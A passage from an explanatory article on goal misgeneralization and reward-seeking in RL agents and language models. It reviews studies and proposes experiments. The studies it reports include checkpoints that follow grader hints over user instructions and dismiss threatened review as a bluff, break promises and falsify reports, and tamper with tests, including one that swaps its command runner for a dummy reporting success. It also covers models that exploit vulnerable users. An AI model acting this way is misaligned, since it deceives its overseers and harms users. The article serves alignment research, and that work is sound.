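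ACE is proprietary, and two of the five researchers, including Armstrong, worked for the company Aligned AI. The researchers say it uses unlabelled data and "diversification", finding several models that fit the training data in different ways. They don't explain the algorithm in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and CoinRun was the only game they tested.

Even if the method works, a designer must obtain examples of the changed conditions before the agent does damage in them. One of the hypotheses must also match the intended goal, and a person must recognize it from the images, which is easy when one picture shows a coin and the other a wall. Shah and colleagues discuss a related approach in which the system keeps many hypotheses and asks a person whenever the hypotheses disagree. They warn that the system can become too cautious if it acts only when all the hypotheses agree, because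 with many hypotheses, some will nearly always disagree.

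## Separating goals in language models and other large agents

A large language model may have learned about the intended goal, the proxy and the difference between them before the experiment starts, because it is pretrained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The mouse in a gridworld, by contrast, learns about cheese only in the experimenter's mazes. The experimenter can also tell the language model the intended goal in words, which nobody could do for the CoinRun agent.

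"Training" a pretrained language model can mean putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which leaves its parameters unchanged, or fine-tuning it on a smaller set of examples, which changes them. It can also mean reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually a program or another model, scores what the model does. The CoinRun design, in which the intended goal and its proxy agree in training and conflict at test, still works for all of these. But a failure at test is evidence about the training only if the original model didn't already behave that way, so the experimenter has to test the original model too.

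### A partner that was always right

One of the 2022 cases involved a large agent that used no language and followed a bot around coloured spheres. The agent came from an earlier project on cultural transmission, meaning learning by watching others. Its worlds were 32 metres square with five spheres to visit, and its reward depended only on its own visits. When the expert bot was present in training, it vanished at random moments, so the agent also learned to remember the order it had been shown.

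For the test, Shah and colleagues stopped the bot from vanishing. They paired the agent separately with an expert, a bot that moved at random, and a bot that always went to a wrong sphere, running 100 random seeds with each. The agent kept following the misleading bot despite the penalties. In training, the expert's route had never led to a penalty, so the agent had no experience of a partner it should stop following.

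The agent was also trained to predict where its partner was. This objective doesn't reward following, but it makes the network more likely to represent the partner clearly, much as the six grids made the dish conspicuous. Training another agent without this objective would show how much it contributed.

### Ten examples in a prompt

Shah and colleagues also found goal misgeneralization in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, using only a prompt. The prompt described a computer system that evaluates expressions with "zero or more unknown variables", asking for any unknown values before giving the answer. It then included ten example dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns, so the computer always asked two questions before answering.

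They then gave Gopher expressions with between zero and three unknowns. For each number of unknowns, they generated 100 random prompts and measured how likely Gopher was to continue with a question or an answer. It generalized correctly to one and three unknowns. When there were no unknowns, it still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", and after the user typed 6, it answered 8. The intended goal was to compute the expression with as few questions as possible, but Gopher behaved as if it had to ask at least one question first.

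Gopher adjusted the number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, so it was not just copying the layout of the examples, which would have produced two questions every time. The prompt also stated the rule in words, so as a whole it was not ambiguous. But the rule described a computer in the third person rather than instructing Gopher. The result shows that consistent examples can outweigh a description, which is a weaker finding than if Gopher had disobeyed a command.

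An experimenter could check whether the examples caused the extra question by keeping the description and removing the dialogues. If the model then answers 6 + 2 directly, the examples are responsible. The experimenter could also replace one of the ten dialogues with one whose expression has no unknowns, so that 10% of the examples distinguish the intended goal from its proxy. If this fixes the failure, it also shows that the model was capable of the intended goal, because Shah and colleagues count prompt changes as a form of quick tuning.

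### Fine-tuning on features that coincide

InstructGPT is a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice, whereas the original GPT-3 continued the prompt with a list of similar questions. Shah and colleagues speculate that the fine-tuning data contained few harmful requests, so the goals "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer if the question is harmless" called for the same response in almost every case.

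They call this only a possible example. The people who compared answers during training were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so they may have preferred this kind of answer. In that case, the model correctly learned from bad feedback. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the feedback on such requests was noisy, with some people preferring the harmful answer and others not. Without knowing which answers people preferred when the goals conflicted, nobody can say whether the feedback was wrong or the model misgeneralized from good feedback.

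An experimenter who builds the fine-tuning data can avoid this problem. Shah and colleagues describe a simple case in which Ribeiro and others trained an image classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies and deliberately chose wolf photos that all had snow in them. Every label was correct, but the classifier learned to call an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture.

The same design works for text, but a language model may already favour one of the features. Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes a model to choose the correct one of two answers, and in the training data the correct answer is always the longer one. At test, the correct answer is always the shorter one. The results might look like this:

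| Fine-tuning data | Chooses the longer, wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30% |
| Correct answer always longer | 70% |
| Length unrelated to correctness | 10% |

The original model already had some preference for long answers, and fine-tuning on the coinciding features strengthened it. The last row shows that the model could have learned to ignore length. If the first row were also 70%, the model would fail the test in the same way, but fine-tuning would not have caused the failure. The two fine-tuned models should train on the same questions for the same number of steps, so that only the correlation differs.

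If the training prompts say "choose the correct answer" and the test prompts don't, the experimenter has changed the instruction as well as the correlation. Running the test both with and without an explicit statement of the goal is still useful, as long as both fine-tuned models and the original receive the same versions. A model that chooses answers by length only when the prompt doesn't mention correctness has a weaker failure than one that does so despite the instruction.

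### An instruction against a hint about the reward

Reinforcement learning introduces another proxy, the judgement of the grader. Unlike a game-playing agent, which has no information about how it is scored, a language model is trained on text about how companies train and test such systems. It may learn to predict what the grader will reward, and to do that instead of what the developer wants.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post from OpenAI, examines a part of the reasoning model o3's training that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. The post defines metagaming as reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. During this period, the rate at which the model remarked on alignment tests that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming overall rose on tests of both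 alignment and capability. In one environment it rose while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

However, a model can mention a grader without basing its actions on the grader. In another of OpenAI's environments, the model reasoned more and more about oversight and reward, but its rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change. *Metagaming matters* therefore leaves open whether the model would follow the grader if it rewarded something other than what the user wanted.

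*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a 2026 forum post, tests this conflict on checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) from the same training run. The prompt gives a direct instruction but also hints that a different answer will be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user asks for an odd number, but a block of metadata shows that the grader rewards even ones. A late checkpoint explicitly disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

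The "gaming rate" in the forum post is how often the model follows the hint. This rate rose as capabilities training went on. Rewording the instruction changed the rate a lot, but the late checkpoint consistently gamed more than both the early one and the finished o3, which had also been through safety training. The late checkpoint even decoded and followed a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language.

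The researchers also told the model, with increasing emphasis, that using the hint would be misaligned, but the late checkpoint still sometimes used it. They added a line saying that some percentage of responses must be checked for compliance with the user's instructions, and the model sometimes used the hint even when the percentage made discovery almost certain. It also sometimes used the hint when told that humans would review the reasoning behind every response that did so. In some of these cases, the model had concluded that the threat was a bluff.

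The increase during training is better evidence than the gaming rate of any single checkpoint. All the checkpoints received the same prompts, so odd wording can't explain the increase by itself. But later checkpoints might also be better at noticing clues and more inclined to treat a conspicuous one as part of the puzzle. A model that finds a grading rule in its prompt might infer that the developers want it to follow that rule. Telling the model explicitly that they don't makes that inference less plausible, though the model may treat the statement as a bluff.

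### Giving the model contrasting beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI avoid this difficulty by leaving the grader's preference out of the prompt. They change what the model believes about the grader beforehand, then watch how it behaves on an ordinary task. They do this partly because the preferences they invent are often implausible, such as OpenAI's leaders insisting on a particular kind of loop in code, and a model would probably not believe them if it read them in a prompt. A capable model may also recognize the conflict as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

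To instil a belief, the researchers fine-tune the model on about 4,600 invented documents that treat the claim as true, including news articles, memos and training manuals. These total about 10 million tokens (word fragments). The documents describe what people or graders prefer but never show an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model might simply imitate that behaviour.

Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader was not enough to separate the goals, because a model that learns the grader likes a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law preferred one coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

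They therefore put two parties in conflict and fine-tuned two copies of the same model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers feature f and the developer prefers its opposite, ¬f. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If R is the rate at which a copy shows feature f, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader f, developer ¬f) − logit R(grader ¬f, developer f),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Using logits prevents the measure from shrinking just because a feature is already very common or very rare.

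To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published parameters, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, since gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but the validation was still only partly successful.

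They then tested four checkpoints of o3 from the capabilities training, using harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. With three such choices, six pairs of parties and two directions, each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over each of the other parties (the users, the leadership and EU law) grew from the early to the late checkpoint. In pairs without the grader, the measure changed much less. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, the gaps should have widened in all pairs. The increase was clear on two of the four sets of tasks they examined most closely, and results were mixed on the other two.

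A further experiment made the model choose between honesty and completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then decide whether to break the promise to finish a programming job. The table gives the behaviour that different kinds of model should show, followed by how often the real checkpoints broke the promise.

| Model | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion |
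|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | Breaks promise | Keeps promise |
| Follows the leadership | Keeps promise | Breaks promise |
| Always honest | Keeps promise | Keeps promise |
| Always completes the task | Breaks promise | Breaks promise |
| Early checkpoint | 40% broken | 24% broken |
| Late checkpoint | 87% broken | 9% broken |

The late checkpoint is close to the first row. Its gap on the logit scale is 1.90 − (−2.31) = 4.21, compared with 0.75 for the early checkpoint. The odds that the late checkpoint broke its promise were about 68 times as high when it believed the grader wanted completion, while the early checkpoint's odds were about twice as high. The same contrast appeared in a second environment, where the model could falsify a report.

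Both sets of documents also made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before the fine-tuning, probably because they made honesty more prominent in general. Comparing two copies removes an effect that is the same for both, but it can't remove every unintended change. The researchers did not broadly compare the fine-tuned models with the originals on unrelated prompts. They also had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean that the model ignores graders or that the training didn't instill the beliefs.

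### When the proxy is the reward itself

The usual remedy for goal misgeneralization is to add training levels that separate the goals, but Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work on a model that seeks reward. As long as the grader is right, doing what it rewards is also what the developer wants, so even a varied set of tasks doesn't distinguish the two goals. When the grader is wrong, the goals conflict, but the reward then favours the proxy. CoinRun's designers could move the coin and keep the reward correct. No equivalent change exists here, so the experimenter has to change the model's beliefs instead.

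Whether the o3 results are cases of goal misgeneralization depends on what the training rewarded. If the grader often rewarded cheating, the model learned to follow a faulty training signal, which would not be goal misgeneralization. OpenAI reports that successful reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading, stayed very rare in the training environments during this period. This suggests that most of the reward was for legitimate work. But even rare rewards for cheating could have influenced the model, and the evidence comes from one training run. A cleaner experiment would train a smaller model only on tasks with graders known to be correct, then apply the contrasting beliefs to copies from before and after training.

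Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had clearly learned from a wrong reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained them on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was larger after this training, rising from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The method can therefore detect that a model follows its grader, but not whether a correct or an incorrect reward taught it to do so.

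When graders reward something unintended, developers can use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the rewarded behaviour is what they want. The model should then be less likely to learn that what is rewarded differs from what is intended. Højmark and colleagues cite work showing that this helps partially but can still lead to bad generalization.

### Telling a wrong reward from a wrong generalization

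An experiment with a visible reward and a hidden goal can easily look like a demonstration of goal misgeneralization. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small test environments from 2017, into text for language models. In five of them, a hidden score includes something the designer cares about that the visible reward omits. In the other four, the two are the same.

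In Boat Race, one of the first group, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it gets visible reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto an arrow and back off it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps and averaged 24 points of visible reward, with a hidden score of 48. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters settled into the back-and-forth movement, which earned about 22 points of visible reward and a hidden score near 0. The two behaviours therefore receive nearly the same visible reward, although the designer wants only the laps.

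The boat example is reward misspecification, because the visible reward and the designer's goal differ on the training track. In CoinRun, they agree on every training level and still agree when the coin moves. One way to tell the two designs apart is to ask what would change if someone corrected the reward and repeated the training on the same levels. Rewarding only completed laps would change the boat's reward for moving back and forth, whereas the careless programmer's correction in CoinRun would change nothing.

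The same map can sometimes serve for either experiment. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a harmful tile. Crossing the tile always lowers the hidden score, but it lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. All four models that Çağatan and Zhao tested without training took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. To turn this into a test of goal misgeneralization, an experimenter could train an agent only with the supervisor present. The reward would then be correct throughout training, and the goals "stay off the tile" and "avoid punishment" would call for the same behavior. Removing the supervisor at test would separate the two goals.

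A low hidden score can also mean that the model didn't know what to do. Çağatan and Zhao worried that models might recognize these well-known environments from pretraining, so their prompts gave only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Not knowing the task evidently caused much of its earlier failure, but not all of it, since the Thinking model had scored 48 without being told.

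Even when the reward is correct, a failure may not be goal misgeneralization. In Distributional Shift, where the reward is correct, GPT-5-mini averaged −34 out of about 40. In one episode it wrongly concluded that it was lined up with the safe gap and walked towards lava, which is a capability failure. In Island Navigation, some of the smaller models learned to head for the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. Drowning quickly incurred fewer step penalties than wandering around. But these models were still earning poor rewards when training ended, so they had never learned to do the task well.

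## Whether greater capability removes the failure

Greater capability could remove goal misgeneralization, make no difference, or replace an obvious proxy with one that is harder to notice. The agents that ran past coins and hoarded keys had no information about the people who trained them. A more capable agent might infer what its designers wanted and do that instead, in which case the failure would disappear as systems improve.

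### An agent that can work out what was meant

In an online discussion of CoinRun, one commenter argued that the most dangerous agents are also the least likely to fail this way. On this view, AI becomes extremely dangerous once it can do science well enough to improve itself, and a scientist has to notice when two hypotheses explain the evidence equally well, then find an experiment that distinguishes them. The first time such an agent found the coin somewhere other than the far right, it would see that its past rewards fit both "get the coin" and "get to the far right". It would give each hypothesis roughly equal probability, try both or ask a person, and repeat this until it was reasonably sure. An agent that couldn't do this would be too poor a scientist to improve itself much. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as a weaker system that is superhumanly persuasive or controls weapons.

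The argument assumes that the agent treats its own goal as uncertain. Training might instead produce an agent that pursues the right-hand end of the level and also knows that its designers meant the coin. Learning what the designers meant changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent already wants to do what they meant. This agent would have no more reason to act on its knowledge than a couple using contraception has to act on knowing that sex evolved for reproduction.

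Developers may be able to train an agent that aims to do what they intend and asks when in doubt. They already train language models to follow instructions, and a model with this aim would get better at fulfilling it with every gain in understanding. But the aim also has a proxy, which is to do what the grader rewards. Training would also have to teach the agent to ask when in doubt. If the intended goal and the proxy agree on every training level, the agent never gains by asking which one is meant, and if asking takes even one step, it gets slightly more reward by not asking.

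Some language models work out the right answer and then give a different one. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models by reinforcement learning with the correct answer always at option A. They then tested the models with the answers shuffled. On a question about the difference in price between two juice boxes, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters correctly calculated 2 dollars, which was option D, and then chose A.

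A second language model judged how often the Qwen model's reasoning supported the right answer but its choice was wrong. This happened in 66% of the test questions, compared with 6% for a copy trained on shuffled answers. A model that always chose A would be wrong on about 75% of the questions, so 66% is close to the maximum. A stricter check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, gave 19%. After 200 more training steps with shuffled answers, the judge's figure fell to about 1%, so the model had kept the ability to choose correctly.

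"Choose A" is barely a goal, and Shah and colleagues would probably not accept it as the non-trivial task their definition requires. The training may also have encouraged the split between reasoning and choice, because it rewarded the final letter and the format but never the reasoning, and in its first stage the models answered with a letter alone. Still, the experiment shows that correct reasoning doesn't have to control what a model does. The late o3 checkpoint is a less trivial case, because it sometimes understood an instruction but followed a hint about the grader instead. Gopher's unnecessary question is weaker evidence, because Gopher may have misunderstood the task.

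### Ambiguity that skill cannot remove

A second argument is that the ambiguity lies in the training data, so greater capability cannot resolve it. Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that are as capable as possible. They describe an environment by its variables and the causal relations between them. A distribution specifies how the variables behave, such as where the coin tends to be. An agent is *robustly capable* in training if it follows an optimal policy under every training distribution.

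Their lemma considers a reward function Ũ that has the same optimal policies as the training reward U throughout training but diverges substantially from U elsewhere. If the training method may produce any robustly capable agent, it may produce one that misgeneralizes its goal.

The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every distribution. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U throughout training, so the method may produce it. Under the distribution where the two goals diverge, the agent is still optimal for Ũ and therefore does very badly on U.

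This agent also has a correct model of its environment, so it doesn't fail through ignorance or lack of skill. More capability would only make it better at pursuing Ũ. The lemma therefore shows that capability alone doesn't guarantee that an agent pursues the intended goal.

The lemma doesn't show that the failure is likely. It depends mainly on the condition that training may produce *any* robustly capable agent, which Friedl and colleagues define partly by what the developers know. Real training methods have inductive biases. If these reliably favoured the intended goal, the condition would be false and the lemma wouldn't apply. Pretraining could provide such a bias, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing may be more likely to learn "answer correctly" than "choose A". The lemma also requires training to be exactly ambiguous between the two goals, although the theorem of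 Abdel Sadek and colleagues covers cases where a few training levels separate them.

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to honesty, using their example of an agent that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. They use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that gives the engineer's verdict instead of the truth.

In suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information provably always makes the correct best guess. An agent that simulates its evaluator, such as an engineer reviewing code, can tell that the code is broken and still give the answer the engineer would give.

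If the engineer makes mistakes during training, greater capability can even make the agent less honest. Another of their theorems states that if the agent could learn to predict these mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A weaker agent that couldn't predict them might answer honestly. This failure isn't goal misgeneralization, because the training reward itself is wrong, though a developer who can't spot the engineer's mistakes would have trouble telling the difference.

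### How the starting point steers training

If the reward is the same for two goals, the agent may learn whichever it was already more inclined to pursue. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove this for a simple model of reinforcement learning. The agent is a mixture of fixed ways of behaving, and it uses behaviour i with probability

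w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ_j e^(η_j).

Training changes only the numbers η_i. If behaviour i earns an average reward of r_i and the whole mixture earns r̄, then η_i changes at the rate w_i(r_i − r̄). The factor w_i appears because the agent can learn from a behaviour only when it tries that behaviour.

Suppose behaviours 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward, r*. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it learns, gives a short derivation of how their ratio changes:

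d/dt ln(w₁/w₂) = (w₁ − w₂)(r* − r̄).

If behaviour 1 starts out more common, the right-hand side stays positive as long as the agent sometimes does worse than r*. The ratio therefore keeps growing, although behaviour 1 never earns more reward than behaviour 2.

For example, suppose an agent initially pursues the intended goal in 6% of its attempts, pursues the proxy in 4% and fails in the other 90%. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. By the time the agent succeeds in 99% of its attempts, the equations give about 91.5% for the intended goal and 7.5% for the proxy. Swapping the two starting shares swaps the final shares but leaves the training scores unchanged.

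In this model, an agent that succeeds almost every time from the start learns very little, because r̄ is already close to r*, and so it mostly keeps its initial inclination. Greater capability before training therefore helps only if it comes with an inclination towards the intended goal. The outcome also depends on which behaviour the agent tries first by chance. When Geodesic simulated training on small samples of attempts, this led runs that began with equal shares of the two behaviours to end with very different shares.

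Geodesic also considers an agent that can honestly solve 80% of its tasks but can cheat successfully on all of them. If cheating is rare at first, the agent initially learns to work honestly, but with enough further training it switches to cheating, which gets more reward. A more capable agent that could honestly solve every task would get the same reward either way, so the outcome would again depend on the starting point.

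Barzdukas and colleagues made a language model behave like such a mixture. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. The questions are the same under both labels. The researchers then used reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero because the model now always answered as Alice.

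The model could still answer the same questions under label A, so it hadn't lost the ability. A 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed the same pattern. But the researchers had built the two characters into the models, so the experiment doesn't show how often a large model would develop such a split by itself. Geodesic likewise warns that its toy models don't prove that language models learn this way. The best evidence from trained agents still comes from small mazes, where Brown and Young found that goals learned early can persist.

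### From crude proxies to subtle ones

A third argument is that capable agents will stop following crude proxies but will follow subtler ones instead. The rule "go right" earns reward in CoinRun but in few other tasks. An agent trained on thousands of different tasks needs a rule that earns reward in all of them, and "do what is graded well" is such a rule. The post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* points to a similar progression in Tree Gridworld, where the agent first cut down trees indiscriminately and later learned to spare the last few. However, that agent eventually lost nearly all its reward by following the first rule. A model that does what an accurate grader scores well never loses reward this way, so more training wouldn't correct the model.

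In 2026, researchers trained two large language models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on varied coding tasks with graders that the models could exploit. Similar experiments had often used one to three tricks that always worked, which a model could memorize. These tasks required a wider range of tricks, and the researchers didn't tell the models about any of them beforehand. Both models learned to cheat reliably. When gpt-oss-120b couldn't tamper with the tests in one environment, it replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success.

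On unfamiliar tasks, the trained models tried to cheat more often than the originals, though not on every task. In one maze task, a model could have searched the computer's files, found the reward function and seen that it was easy to exploit. The models often didn't search thoroughly, but the few times a model found the function, it exploited it. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks for particular situations and only a weak drive to use them instead of making an honest attempt. They found almost no wider misconduct, such as sabotage, beyond what the original Kimi model already showed on one test.

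These results count against the third argument in its simplest form. A model that generally pursued good grades should have improved fairly evenly wherever it could cheat. The graders also rewarded cheating, so the training favoured pursuing grades more strongly than correct grading would have. But nearly all the tasks involved software, and the researchers say that their training may have been too weak. A model might also pursue high grades but not be capable enough to work out that it could look for the reward function.

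The o3 results of Højmark and colleagues suggest the opposite, since the preference for the grader grew even though successful cheating stayed very rare. But these results come from a single training run. Subtler proxies are therefore a reasonable worry for more capable models, but it isn't established that training usually produces them.

### What happens in larger and better-trained models

Mishra and colleagues ran the closest available study of model size. They trained ten models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, usually using three seeds each. The table shows, for some of these models, the share of test questions where the reasoning was right but the choice was wrong, according to the judge.

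| Model | Trained on shuffled answers | Trained with the answer always at A |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 22% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 6% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 3% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2% | 29% |

The split between reasoning and choice is largest in the mid-sized Qwen models. The smallest model often can't solve the problem, while the two largest usually solve it and choose the right answer. But size isn't the whole explanation. The Llama model was 82% accurate after training on shuffled answers, whereas after training with the answer always at A, it chose A 94% of the time and was only 31% accurate.

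The larger Qwen models may have resisted the proxy because the problems were too easy for them. The training method has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the average. If all the answers are correct, they score the same for correctness, so switching to A would not raise the model's score. A weaker model gets many answers wrong, so its score rises as soon as it starts choosing A. To separate the effect of model size from the effect of easy problems, an experimenter would have to give the larger models harder problems.

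Progress in training can also make a shortcut more likely. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for running code. In one version, they put a tag resembling the label of a web index on every factual question. They then added the tag to school maths problems. The model searched the web for 40% of the problems with the tag and 1% of those without it. Its accuracy barely changed, so a test that checked only the answers would have missed the change in tool use.

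Yang and colleagues put tags suggesting computer code on the maths problems in training, but these had little comparable effect. The model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% in training, but on maths it stayed between 45% and 50%. They conclude that a model is more likely to form the shortcut for a tool it has learned to use well. When they put the code tags on the factual questions instead, searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 percentage points, so the tag's meaning mattered too.

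The experiment didn't compare models of different ability. The model wasn't obviously worse at maths than at factual questions when training began, but it improved by different amounts on the two. A model that learns little from its training will also learn few of the accidental patterns in it, which can make a weak model look more robust than it is.

Studies of related failures also find no general benefit from size. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that misleading correlations harmed models' recall of facts and their ability to decline questions about unknown people no less at 1 billion parameters than at 100 million. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens trained eleven models to advise simulated users. Some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful choices or repeating their political views, so the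 reward itself was imperfect and the failure wasn't strictly goal misgeneralization.

The researchers calculated the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between a model's size and how much more it exploited these users than others. In a therapy setting, where the prompt described the user's vulnerabilities, this gap tended to be smaller in larger models (−0.84). In two other settings, where the model had to infer the type of user from a message's style, the gap tended to be larger in larger models (0.81 and 0.72). Further experiments suggest that both the model's assigned role and the hidden clues contributed to this reversal. Greater capability could help a model find a harmless way to please a user, but it could also help the model recognize whom to exploit.

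### An experiment that would test the question directly

The best test would train models of several sizes on a single pair of goals that coincide in training, such as "choose the correct answer" and "choose A". The models should come from one family, so that their earlier training is as similar as possible. For each size, the experimenter would pick problems that the model initially solves about half the time, then train it until it earns, say, 95% of the available reward. Every model then starts with similar room to improve, and none can appear to avoid misgeneralizing just because it learned nothing.

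Each model size needs four trained versions. Two are trained with the correct answer always at A, and two with its position shuffled. Within each pair, one version's prompt states the goal, for example that the answer must be mathematically correct and that its position doesn't matter, while the other's only explains how to respond. Each version keeps the same prompt wording in training and testing, so the instruction doesn't change along with the correlation.

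The main outcome is the proxy rate, the share of distinguishing questions on which the model chooses the proxy. Here these are the questions whose correct answer isn't A. The shuffled versions provide the baseline:

excess proxy rate = P(chooses A, trained with the answer at A) − P(chooses A, trained on shuffled answers).

The experimenter should also report accuracy on questions where A is correct, much as Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the return on non-distinguishing levels. A test like that of Mishra and colleagues has about 100 distinguishing questions out of 135, which gives one model's proxy rate a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. With 1,000 distinguishing questions, the standard error would be at most 1.6 points. Several seeds are still necessary, because chance early in training may determine which goal a model learns.

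| Excess proxy rate as models get larger | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Falls with both prompts | Larger models favour the intended goal even when the reward doesn't |
| Falls only when the prompt names the goal | Larger models make better use of the instruction, but still need it |
| Stays high with both prompts | Greater capability doesn't help with this pair |
| Rises with both prompts | Larger models learn the proxy more readily |

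The study by Mishra and colleagues already has several model sizes, a coinciding pair and shuffled controls. It doesn't match problem difficulty to each model or compare prompts that name the goal with prompts that don't, so it can't distinguish the first two rows.

The experimenter should also ask each model to solve the same problems in a separate conversation, without answer options. If a model gives the right number there but chooses A in the test, it can solve the problem but isn't using that ability in the test. If it gets the number wrong, its choice of A may be only a guess.

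Even if the proxy rate fell to zero, the result would apply only to this crude proxy. To test the third argument, the experimenter would repeat the study with a subtler pair, such as "write code that works" and "write code that the reviewer approves". In training, the reviewer would judge every program correctly. The test would use tasks that often lead to mistakes the reviewer is known to miss but hidden checks can catch. If the third argument is right, larger models would stop choosing A but would more often write code that passes the review and fails the checks.
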